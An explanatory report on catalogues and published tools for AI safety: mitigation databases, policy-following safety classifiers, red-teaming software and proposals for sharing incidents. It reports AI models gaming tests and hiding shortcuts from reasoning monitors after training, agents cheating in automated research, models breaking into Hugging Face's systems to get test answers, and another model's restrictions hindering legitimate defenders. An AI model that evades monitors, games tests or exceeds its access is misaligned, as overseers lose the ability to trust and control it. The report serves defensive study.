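| Category | Mitigations | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
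| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | |

Only nine of the 831 mitigations concern model alignment. This might be partly because alignment research is hard to separate from capabilities research, as Blomquist and colleagues point out. A simpler explanation is that the team looked for lists of things organisations should do, which cover committees and audits more than training methods. Saeri and colleagues warn that the size of a category doesn't show how important its mitigations are or how many companies use them.

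They acknowledge other limits too. They did not search systematically, and left out documents in other languages and mitigations for particular industries. They did not assess how well any mitigation works, what it costs or how it interacts with others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative instructs AI assistants that use its data to keep mitigations separate from evidence that they work.

Many of the source documents don't specify which risk a mitigation addresses, so a developer can't simply look up a risk and find the measures that reduce it. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) present a website that shows risks, incidents and governance documents side by side in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*. In April 2026, they were still exploring a systematic link from risks to mitigations.

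Another way to build a catalogue is to record how people respond after something goes wrong. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and prompted AI to extract the responses, which they found in 6,893 articles. About 40 percent of the labels they assigned were for responses that the MIT categories did not cover, such as restricting a feature or taking legal action.

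One of the four added categories is "Avoidance & Denial". Denying a problem does not lower the risk, so the list is a catalogue of responses, only some of which are mitigations. Despite the paper's title, the counts measure only how often journalists reported each response. Finding out what worked would require checking whether the same kind of incident happened again.

### From a database item to a library entry

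The MIT database lists input and output filtering among its technical mitigations. One of its sources, the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024), describes this as monitoring a model's outputs for dangerous material, such as apparent malware or the genetic sequences of viruses, and its inputs for violations of the usage policy.

An engineer learns from this description what to look for and where, but not how to build the filter, how strict to make it or how well to expect it to work. In the survey, the engineer will find the same sentence and references to two policy documents.

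Some items contain even less detail. "Cost-inducing training for malicious use" comes from Gipiškis, Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. Its whole description in the database is "Design AI models to make post-training modifications too costly for malicious uses". Such training could be very valuable for open-weight models, but the description gives only the goal, without a method.

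The table below shows what a fuller entry for an input filter might contain. **It is an illustration. The filter does not exist, and all the figures are invented.**

| Field | Illustrative entry: input filter for biological weapons requests |
|---|---|
| Threat addressed | A person without specialist training asks a chatbot for help making a biological weapon. The filter offers no protection if someone steals the model. |
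| Method | 1. Write rules that separate forbidden requests from permitted ones, with examples close to the line. 2. Use a language model to generate 40,000 example requests, half of them permitted, and have biologists check a sample. 3. Train a small language model on the examples to estimate the probability that a request is forbidden. 4. Block requests that score 0.8 or higher. |
| Required access | The developer must be able to check each request before it reaches the chatbot. The method does not require access to the chatbot's trained parameters. |
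| Test | 1,000 forbidden and 100,000 ordinary requests, none of them used in training. Five outside testers, who knew the rules, then spent 40 hours each trying to get past the filter. |
| Measured effect | The filter blocked 940 of the 1,000 forbidden requests. The chatbot answered 200 of them without the filter and 30 with it. Two of the five testers got past the filter. |
| Cost | Six weeks' work for two engineers and two weeks' for a biologist. Each request takes 0.1 seconds longer and needs 3 percent more computing power. |
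| Side effects | The filter wrongly blocked 200 of the 100,000 ordinary requests, mostly questions about biology coursework. |
| Known limits | It misses some requests that a user splits into harmless-looking steps. The authors tested it only on text in English. |
| Version | Version 1.2, tested in November 2026 on one named chatbot. Repeat the test whenever the chatbot or the rules change. |
| Maintainer | A named team with a contact address, a source of funding and a date for the next review. |

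The most important figure in this entry is the drop from 200 answers to 30. The filter blocked 94 percent of the forbidden requests, but the chatbot would have refused most of those anyway. The more of these requests a developer's chatbot already refuses, the less the developer would gain from the filter.

The number of test requests affects how precise the result is. With 940 of 1,000 forbidden requests blocked, the true rate for requests of that kind is probably between 92 and 95 percent. Blocking 47 of 50 would also give 94 percent, but the true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 98 percent. Neither range accounts for attackers who invent requests unlike those in the test, so the entry reports the outside testers' results separately.

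Side effects that look small as percentages can affect many of a company's requests. If a chatbot receives 10 million ordinary requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.2% of them, it blocks about 20,000. A company might accept that for a general chatbot but not for one it sells to biology teachers.

Contributors might not want to publish such an entry in full. They could share the exact threshold and the testers' successful prompts only with approved readers, as IBBIS does with its most sensitive data on redesigned proteins.

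### Catalogues organised by attack

MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, organises its catalogues around what attackers do. ATT&CK lists methods that attackers have used against real computer networks and links them to mitigations. For example, a company can look up password guessing and find defences such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. It can also look up a defence to see which attacks it is meant to stop.

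D3FEND, a related MITRE catalogue, has more detail on the defences. A typical entry explains how a defence works, gives practical considerations and cites sources, which are often patents. MITRE links defences to attacks through the things they both act on. For example, D3FEND links an attack that hides malicious code in a file to defences that analyse files. A company can infer from such a link that a defence is relevant, but not that it will catch the attack.

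ATLAS extends this approach to attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting the training data or stealing the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST publication, also classifies attacks on machine learning and their mitigations.

One mitigation in ATLAS conflicts with the idea of a public library. MITRE advises organisations to limit what they publish about the machine learning technology in their products, because attackers can use this information to choose targets and tailor attacks. A developer could follow much of this advice and still contribute to a library by describing a filter without revealing which products use it. But the illustrative entry names the chatbot on which the authors tested the filter, and omitting the name would make the results harder for other developers to interpret.

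Shared names for attacks also make it easier to compare defences. MITRE has tested commercial security products by imitating a known group of attackers step by step. It publishes what each product detected but doesn't rank the products. An AI safety library could similarly run the same attacks against several filters, which would be more informative than letting each filter's developers choose their own test.

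Organising a library by attack works less well for accidents. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files by mistake, there is no attack to look up. Gipiškis and colleagues instead start from sources of risk, which can include accidents and poor testing as well as attacks, and pair them with mitigations. In one example given by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, they suggest methods for detecting when test questions have leaked into a model's training data, which inflates its scores. They also put their catalogue in the public domain, so a library could copy the text without asking permission.

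### What AI companies report doing

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (June 2025) covers methods that the industry body's members use or are researching. It groups them into five types: removing dangerous knowledge from a model, training the model to behave well, detecting and stopping misuse, controlling who has access, and helping others defend themselves.

The descriptions are much more useful to an engineer than those in the MIT database because they discuss advantages and drawbacks. For instance, an engineer who wants to detect dangerous requests could compare four options:

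| Option | How it works | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | A language model receives instructions to judge whether a text is harmful | Quick to set up and change | Slow and expensive when there are many texts to check |
| Trained classifier | Developers train a model specifically to recognise harmful text | Usually cheaper and faster to run, and can check an answer as the chatbot writes it | Takes longer to develop |
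| Probe | A very simple classifier reads the chatbot's internal calculations | Adds almost no cost or delay | Usually needs retraining for each new version of the chatbot |
| Human review | Staff read conversations that software has flagged | Better at judging ambiguous cases | Slow, and raises privacy concerns |

The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training. Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others may be able to restore it with a little further training. These warnings could keep an engineer from relying on a method that is easy to reverse.

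This material would help fill in the method, access, cost and limits fields of a library entry, but it contains too few measurements to fill in the effect. The report also rarely identifies which member uses which method. It mixes methods in use with methods under research, which makes it hard to tell which have worked in a real product. Some members have separately published tools that other developers can run.

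The Forum recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately, and the illustrative entry shows why. The chatbot alone answered 20 percent of the forbidden requests, and the filter missed 6 percent. If these failures were unrelated, 12 in 1,000 requests would get past both. In the entry, 30 do, because a request worded cleverly enough to get past the filter is also more likely to get an answer from the chatbot. A developer who multiplied the failure rates from two library entries would often overestimate how well the safeguards work together.

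Results also depend on testing conditions. According to the Forum, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that the results err on the side of caution. If only one of two filters was tested this way, the other might look better only because its test was easier.

### Expert opinion in 2024

Without measurements, researchers can compare mitigations by asking experts. In 2024, Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people to judge whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical services, harm to democracy, biological and similar threats, and discrimination. Of those invited, 76 replied.

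Reporting incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70 to 91 percent of the experts, depending on the risk, agreeing that it would be effective. The range for input and output filtering was 51 to 84 percent. At least 91 percent of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible.

These figures record what a particular group believed about the AI models of 2024 and are not evidence that the measures work. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well under a competent regulator's supervision. A developer who copies a filter from a library may work under none of these conditions.

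The survey also counted how many experts agreed that a measure reduces risk, so even a measure that nearly all of them agreed on might reduce it only slightly. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry, so the survey had little input from the people most likely to know why a measure fails in practice.

### A proposed resource hub

A catalogue's quality also depends on whether someone keeps it up to date. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a selective public hub for AI security tools, guidance and training materials. Each item would have the date of its last review and a note on when to use it ("best for X, not for Y"). Outdated items would also have a deprecation marker warning people not to rely on them. A "Start here" section would help software developers who aren't security experts.

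The hub came first for cost-effectiveness in a ranking based on expert scores, but was not in the top ten for importance. The experts apparently saw it as a modest improvement that would take little effort. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but the hub isn't among the recommendations they say would benefit their business.

The proposed labels would solve part of the quality problem by helping engineers avoid abandoned tools and quickly find the ones meant for a particular job. The example filter might carry a usage note that it is unsuitable for chatbots that accept requests in French, which would save a French company weeks of wasted work.

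Other labels are easy to misread. A recent review date might only mean that a curator checked that the links still worked. Gekker and colleagues also suggest labels such as "commonly used", but a filter can be popular without being effective, and popularity gives attackers more reason to look for ways past it. A "benchmarked" label is more informative if it links to the results and names the model tested.

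It is easy to mark a tool as deprecated when its authors stop maintaining it. Telling when a filter has stopped working is harder, because attackers may have found new ways around it even if its code hasn't changed. Checking whether it still works requires someone to keep attacking it.

That makes a large difference to the workload. Suppose a hub has 50 entries and reviews each one twice a year. If a review takes four hours, the total is 400 hours a year, which one person could do part-time. If each review instead repeats the 200 hours of outside testing in the illustrative entry, the total is 20,000 hours, or about 12 full-time jobs. Reviewing all 831 items in the MIT database twice a year would take about 6,600 hours even at four hours each, which is a good reason to keep the hub selective.

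Gekker and colleagues suggest starting with one curator or a small team, and testing a few high-impact tools more thoroughly if there is enough money. This is a sensible start, but it leaves the thorough testing, the most valuable part, until last. The MIT database shows how hard it can be to move beyond the first stage. In August, Lloyd George (2025) reported in *Explore the Frameworks in the AI Risk Mitigation Database* that a more systematic review was under way, but the December paper still covered the original 13 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also relies partly on temporary fellowships, which funded some of the work on the database and on the website that Michaels and colleagues described.

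The Frontier Model Forum has more technical expertise, but its staff would have to be willing to mark a member's safeguard as ineffective. MITRE has decades of experience with public catalogues, although its CVE programme nearly lost its government funding in 2025. An endowment like the one that supports IBBIS would reduce both problems, provided the donors had no say over individual entries.

One organisation doesn't have to do all these jobs. The researchers who create a technique are best placed to keep its instructions current, and developers who adopt it can report failures through the public issue tracker that Gekker and colleagues recommend. Neither group should be the final judge of how well it works, since its creators have a reason to overstate its success and adopters may not notice the attacks it misses. An independent team should therefore test at least the most widely used safeguards,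 and a library's founders would need to budget for that from the start.

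## Safety tools and methods that AI developers have published

Some AI developers have published safety techniques that others can run or follow step by step, including finished classifiers, testing software and a method for removing dangerous material from training data. A developer who downloads one gets much more than most catalogue entries provide, but still has to adapt it and check that it works.

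### A classifier that reads the policy

Developers usually train a safety classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden under a policy. The classifier learns the policy only from these examples, so a company that changes the policy has to retrain the classifier.

In October 2025, OpenAI released an alternative, the gpt-oss-safeguard models. They read a written policy each time they check a piece of text, so a company can change the rules by editing the policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that OpenAI first built a similar tool for its own products by rewarding a model when its judgements matched those of human experts.

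The public models come in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). Anyone can download, modify and sell them under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence also lets users use any of the publisher's patents that the software needs, much as Volvo let other car makers use its seat belt patent.

Suppose the maker of a homework app for teenagers wants to stop messages that encourage dangerous stunts. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes steps like these:

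1. The developer writes a policy containing instructions, definitions, criteria for allowed and forbidden content, and examples close to the line. Early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, works best. The developer could also start from a free set of teen safety policies that OpenAI has published.
2. The app sends the policy and a user's message to the classifier, with a setting for how much reasoning it should do.
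3. The classifier writes out its reasoning and gives a label. Under OpenAI's policy on dangerous activities, a question about where to buy the allergy medicine Benadryl is allowed. The same question is forbidden if the user wants the medicine for an online challenge.
4. The app acts on the label. It might block forbidden messages and send unclear ones to a human reviewer.

OpenAI supplies only the third step in finished form. The developer has to provide the computers, connect the classifier to the app, decide what each label should trigger, and find people to review unclear cases.

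### How accurate it is

OpenAI tested the models by giving them several of its own policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results:

| Model | Answers with every label correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tool | 52.2% |
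| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model | 43.2% |
| The larger version before safeguard training | 32.5% |

These figures understate how accurately the models judge individual policies, because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. If there were ten policies and mistakes on them were unrelated, a model that judged each one correctly 92.6 percent of the time would get all ten right only 46 percent of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy on each. The most accurate tool in the table is the only one that OpenAI did not release.

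On public tests the gap is smaller. OpenAI reports F1 scores, which combine missed violations and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct flags, false alarms and misses, as in the score for DNA screening software. On a set of examples that OpenAI published in 2022, both public models scored 82.9 percent and the internal tool scored 82.8 percent. On ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot, the public models scored 79.3 and 79.9 percent and the internal tool scored 81.3 percent.

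An F1 score depends heavily on how common violations are in the test. Take a classifier that catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless messages. In a test with 1,000 messages of each kind, it catches 800 violations and raises 20 false alarms, for an F1 score of 88 percent. If an app has 1,000 violations among 100,000 messages, the same classifier raises 1,980 false alarms and its F1 score drops to 42 percent. The homework app's developer therefore has to test the classifier on a labeled sample of the app's own messages.

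OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which may be too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI itself runs small, fast classifiers first and uses the reasoning tool only on the content they flag. Even so, this kind of reasoning has used up to 16 percent of the total computing power in some of its recent launches.

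Developers can use the written reasoning to see why a policy is producing odd results, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. It is therefore not a reliable record for justifying a decision to a user.

### A smaller classifier from a competitor

On 4 August 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, which also follows a policy that the user writes. It has only 3 billion parameters, checks images as well as text, and runs on a single graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents the release as part of Mistral's membership of the Open Secure AI Alliance. According to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, the company does not offer the model as an online service, so users have to run it themselves.

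The user phrases the policy as a yes/no question, such as whether a message promotes violence. The model calculates one number for "yes" and another for "no", and the software turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

*s* = e^(*z*yes) / (e^(*z*yes) + e^(*z*no))

If the numbers are 2 and 0, the score is 0.88. Mistral counts any score above 0.5 as a violation in its tests, but a user who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold.

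In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe a training recipe that is useful in its own right. They gathered public safety datasets that classified harm in incompatible ways and converted them all into yes/no questions, producing 45.2 million text examples. They then had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one, which taught the classifier to tell similar rules apart.

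Mistral measured what each stage added, using policies that differed from those in the training data. Before any safety training, the model flagged nothing. After training on the public datasets, it caught 46 percent of violations. Adding the rewritten texts raised this to 95 percent, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 91 to 76 percent. Blending several versions of the model then raised that share to 92 percent but reduced the violations caught to 86 percent. Shared data was therefore enough for a cautious classifier that missed more than half of the violations, but Mistral had to add its own work to get a good one.

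Calvi and colleagues also tested OpenAI's smaller model:

| | gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 20 billion | 3 billion |
| Output | A label with written reasoning | A score |
| Average F1 on text | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| F1 on unfamiliar policies | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| F1 on users' messages in English | 87.7% | 91.4% |
| F1 on users' messages in Indonesian | 78.5% | 55.5% |

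Mistral ran this comparison and designed the test of unfamiliar policies, so it had some influence over how its own product would look, but it still published results in which OpenAI's model did better. The language scores matter most to a new user. A company in Jakarta that looked only at the average would think the two models equally good, but with Shieldstral it would miss many more violations, or raise many more false alarms, than with OpenAI's model.

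### ROOST as a maintainer

Small platforms may lack the staff to assemble these parts. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit, builds and maintains free safety software for them. OpenAI, Google, Discord and the games company Roblox formed it in February 2025 with $27 million, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

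ROOST spent months working with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, helping to find out what developers needed, testing the model and contributing to the user guide. It also runs an online community where users of open safety models can compare test results and report problems. A library could use reports like these to fill in the fields for known limits in its entries.

Osprey, one of ROOST's own tools, applies a platform's rules to events as they happen. A simple rule can immediately block a message that contains a known scam link. For a message that might be satire, Osprey can call the classifier gpt-oss-safeguard, then record which rule triggered the call, which part of the policy applied and the classifier's reason. This saves money because the expensive classifier runs only on ambiguous cases.

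ROOST is better placed to maintain tools than to judge them. OpenAI helped to found ROOST, and ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, praised gpt-oss-safeguard in OpenAI's announcement as "skillful at understanding different policies". A library needs independent testing, which someone else would have to do.

### Software for testing models

Developers have also published tools for finding out how a model misbehaves. Three well-known ones do different jobs:

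- **Inspect**, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a general framework for writing and running tests. A test consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a method of scoring the results. Other researchers can rerun the same test on another model.
- **Garak**, from the chip maker NVIDIA, scans a model for known weaknesses. It sends prompts based on existing attacks, checks the answers for signs of failure and reports how often each attack succeeded.
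- **Petri**, which Anthropic released in October 2025, looks for problems that nobody has written a fixed test for. The user describes a situation in ordinary language. One AI model then plays the people and software in that situation over several turns of conversation, and another scores how the tested model behaved.

All three have licences that permit commercial use. They are easier to transfer than classifiers because a developer can run the same test on a new model with little extra work. But interpreting the results takes judgement. Garak can give a good score to a model that is vulnerable to an attack not on its list. Petri relies on an AI model to judge what counts as bad behaviour, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

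### Published rules for behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models set out how each company wants its models to behave, including how they should handle honesty, dangerous requests and conflicting instructions. Both companies have released these documents under a CC0 dedication, which gives up copyright as far as the law allows. A competitor can copy or rewrite them without asking permission or giving credit.

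These documents describe how a model should behave but contain little about how to train it to behave that way, so they are not safety techniques by themselves. They are more useful when combined with the tools. For example, a developer could turn a rule against flattery into a Petri scenario in which a user asks for praise of a bad business plan, or a rule about dangerous requests into a policy for a classifier.

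### Removing dangerous material from training data

Classifiers give little protection once an open-weight model is public, since anyone who runs the model can leave them out. The Frontier Model Forum warned that a little further training can also undo the model's safety training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's initial training makes it harder to add later.

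They first searched the training documents for terms associated with biological threats. In the strict version of the method, they removed every document that the search flagged. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to keep the flagged documents it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered and some on unfiltered data, and compared them.

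The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than the unfiltered models and did as well on unrelated subjects. The team then attacked the filtered models by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods, but they could still use dangerous information if it appeared in a prompt or they found it with a search tool.

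This is close to a complete library entry, with a method, a cost, a measured effect and a known limit. It also comes with the trained models, so other researchers can try new attacks on them. But a developer can't apply the method to a model that already exists, because the filtering has to happen before training. The test models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

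A commercial developer reported a weaker result in another field. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The filtered model still scored far higher than the previous model, which scored 33 percent.

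One likely reason is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, while biological threats are a narrower subject. A developer can remove instructions for attacks, but removing everything that teaches a model how software works would make the model much less useful. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because the models differ enormously in size and the tests measure different things. Moonshot's figures also don't show how easily someone could restore the lost skill with further training, which was the main question for O'Brien and colleagues.

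AI companies were already filtering dangerous material out of training data before *Deep Ignorance* appeared, so Moonshot's filtering is not evidence that it used the paper's method.

### Learning from a training mistake

A developer can also help others by publishing a failure. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use software to monitor that reasoning for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to edit a test so that a faulty program passes.

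Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts of this kind to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have greatly underestimated the problem.

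Without Google's model or data, another developer can still use this result to check whether any of its own penalties affect the written reasoning, and to compare what a model does with what it admits to. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Google advising the rest of the industry to keep reasoning transparent and stating that it avoids training directly against its monitors.

OpenAI had earlier reported a similar accident with a more reassuring outcome. It investigated whether the mistake had made the affected models' reasoning harder to monitor and concluded that any effect was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* provided an outside assessment of OpenAI's evidence. The reviewer thought the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise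 have caused. The two cases suggest that the damage depends on how strongly the training acts on the reasoning, so a library would benefit from recording both.

In April 2026, OpenAI released tests that developers can use to check their own models. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides most of the test data and the code for a measure called g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad behaviour that a monitor catches by the share of good behaviour that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the bad behaviour and clears 80 percent of the good scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the good behaviour.

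Google was less open about its defences. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long, but Mowshowitz complains that it describes its safeguards vaguely to protect trade secrets. The report lists types of classifier and monitor without the detail another developer would need to build them. The training mistake may have been easier to share because the lesson is simple and reveals little about how to build a competing product.

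### Techniques that AI agents produce

AI systems may soon contribute to safety libraries. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to improve small open-weight models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on ten problems. These included deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

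For each problem, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's papers, code and scores.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

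*c* = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a score from 60 to 80 out of 100 gets 0.5. The researchers combined the scores from several tests by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if a method fails to improve any one of them. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0. Using the geometric mean stopped the agents from doing well on one test and ignoring the rest. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

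The best method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements were often partial. In two sycophancy runs used as comparisons for other experiments, the agents achieved 23 and 29 percent of the possible improvement.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents could test and revise about 150 methods for each problem, while the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not improve it after seeing the results. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

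Sharing seems to have helped the agents. When the researchers stopped them from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the improvement fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent of the maximum possible. Removing the survey of published research lowered it from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain some of the difference, but direct measurements of how much a shared record of techniques helps its users are rare.

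### Whether the results carry over to large models

The researchers applied the winning methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and the gains on the unseen test remained. This is encouraging for developers who want to test techniques on small models before using them on larger ones. But even the largest model tested was far smaller than those that frontier developers sell.

They also ran the agents for a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the agents reduced all ten problems together. In another test, they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released.

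These experiments show that the search for methods can work on large models, but not that a method found on a small model will work on a large one, because the agents looked for new solutions each time. The 65 percent figure is probably too high, because the agent used the same kind of audit to choose its best attempt. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the long further training that a commercial model goes through.

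This suggests that a library should record the size of the model each technique worked on, and treat a result on a small model as a reason to test the technique on a larger one. It may also be worth sharing the software that runs the search, which Chen and colleagues have published along with their tests.

Entries from AI agents would need checking. The project produced 1,601 methods, and the researchers found cheating in 39 of them. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, an agent copied the format of the tests into its training data or disguised a method that broke the rules. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

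Honest mistakes could be harder to catch. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI systems could produce convincing safety research with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model. The argument applies mainly to questions whose answers are hard to check. Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing tests, which makes errors easier to find, but a method can pass every test and still fail in situations the tests don't cover.

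### Evidence that other developers use these tools

Download counts are easy to find but are a poor measure of how much a model is used. One company can download a model many times through automated systems, and a student may download it once and never open it. A company that runs a classifier on its own computers doesn't have to tell anyone it is doing so.

There is better evidence that developers build on one another's work. Mozilla.ai has added OpenAI's classifier to any-guardrail, a library that lets programmers use different safety classifiers through the same commands. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a small change, an extra instruction that makes the classifier end each answer with one of two fixed words so that other software can read it. Adding the classifier to the library saves programmers work, but doesn't show how many of them use it in a product.

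Mistral's Shieldstral is a clearer case of reuse by a competitor. Mistral trained it on public safety data, tested it on examples that OpenAI had published, and compared it with classifiers from OpenAI, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba. Anthropic built Petri on the British government's Inspect. Testing tools and data may spread more easily than safeguards because a company can use them without relying on a competitor's product to protect its customers.

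AI agents also make heavy use of published techniques. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 98 percent of the methods for reducing sycophancy built on an approach from a 2023 paper. The agents read the paper without persuasion and tested many variations on the approach within days. A library with clear, detailed entries could be especially useful to them.

None of this evidence shows whether the tools reduce harm. OpenAI tested its classifier with the safety company SafetyKit, the consultancy Tomoro and the chat platform Discord before release, but its announcement doesn't say how much harmful content any of them stopped. A platform could measure this by turning the classifier on for a random half of its conversations and having people check a sample from each half. It would have to repeat the comparison over time, because attackers can also download the classifier and practise getting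 past it.

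## The Shared AI Findings Exchange and its planned catalogue

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed in August 2026, would start from failures, whereas companies that publish safety tools mostly release what has worked for them. Companies would report in confidence when their AI agents broke into something or nearly did, and the exchange would look for common causes and publish defences against them. It would combine the roles of two aviation programmes, NASA's confidential reporting system and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which chooses remedies.

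### The July 2026 incident and the Alliance

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Mboizi (2026) reports in *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* that the models obtained answers to the test from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of events, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

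In a second disclosure, on 31 July, Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack spread to a real cybersecurity company (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026).

Hugging Face's staff first turned to a leading AI lab's model when responding to the intruder, but Fortune (2026) reports that the model's restrictions on hacking hindered them. They switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* presents this as proof that defenders need models they can run themselves. A closed developer could also solve the problem by lifting some restrictions for defenders whose identity it has checked,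 but this would be difficult to arrange during an attack.

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July to develop and share open defences for software and AI agents. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the Hugging Face incident as the reason. The Stack links the launch to the release of Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model from Moonshot. The Alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first week, and members contributed tools such as NVIDIA's Garak. On 2 September NVIDIA handed the Alliance over to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects that competitors work on together.

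### What members would report

Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members published the SAFE draft on 4 August as a request for comments. Hugging Face was the victim of the July incident, and CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on it.

The draft is open to AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could attend as observers without any control. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three kinds of incident that members would have to report:

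- An AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
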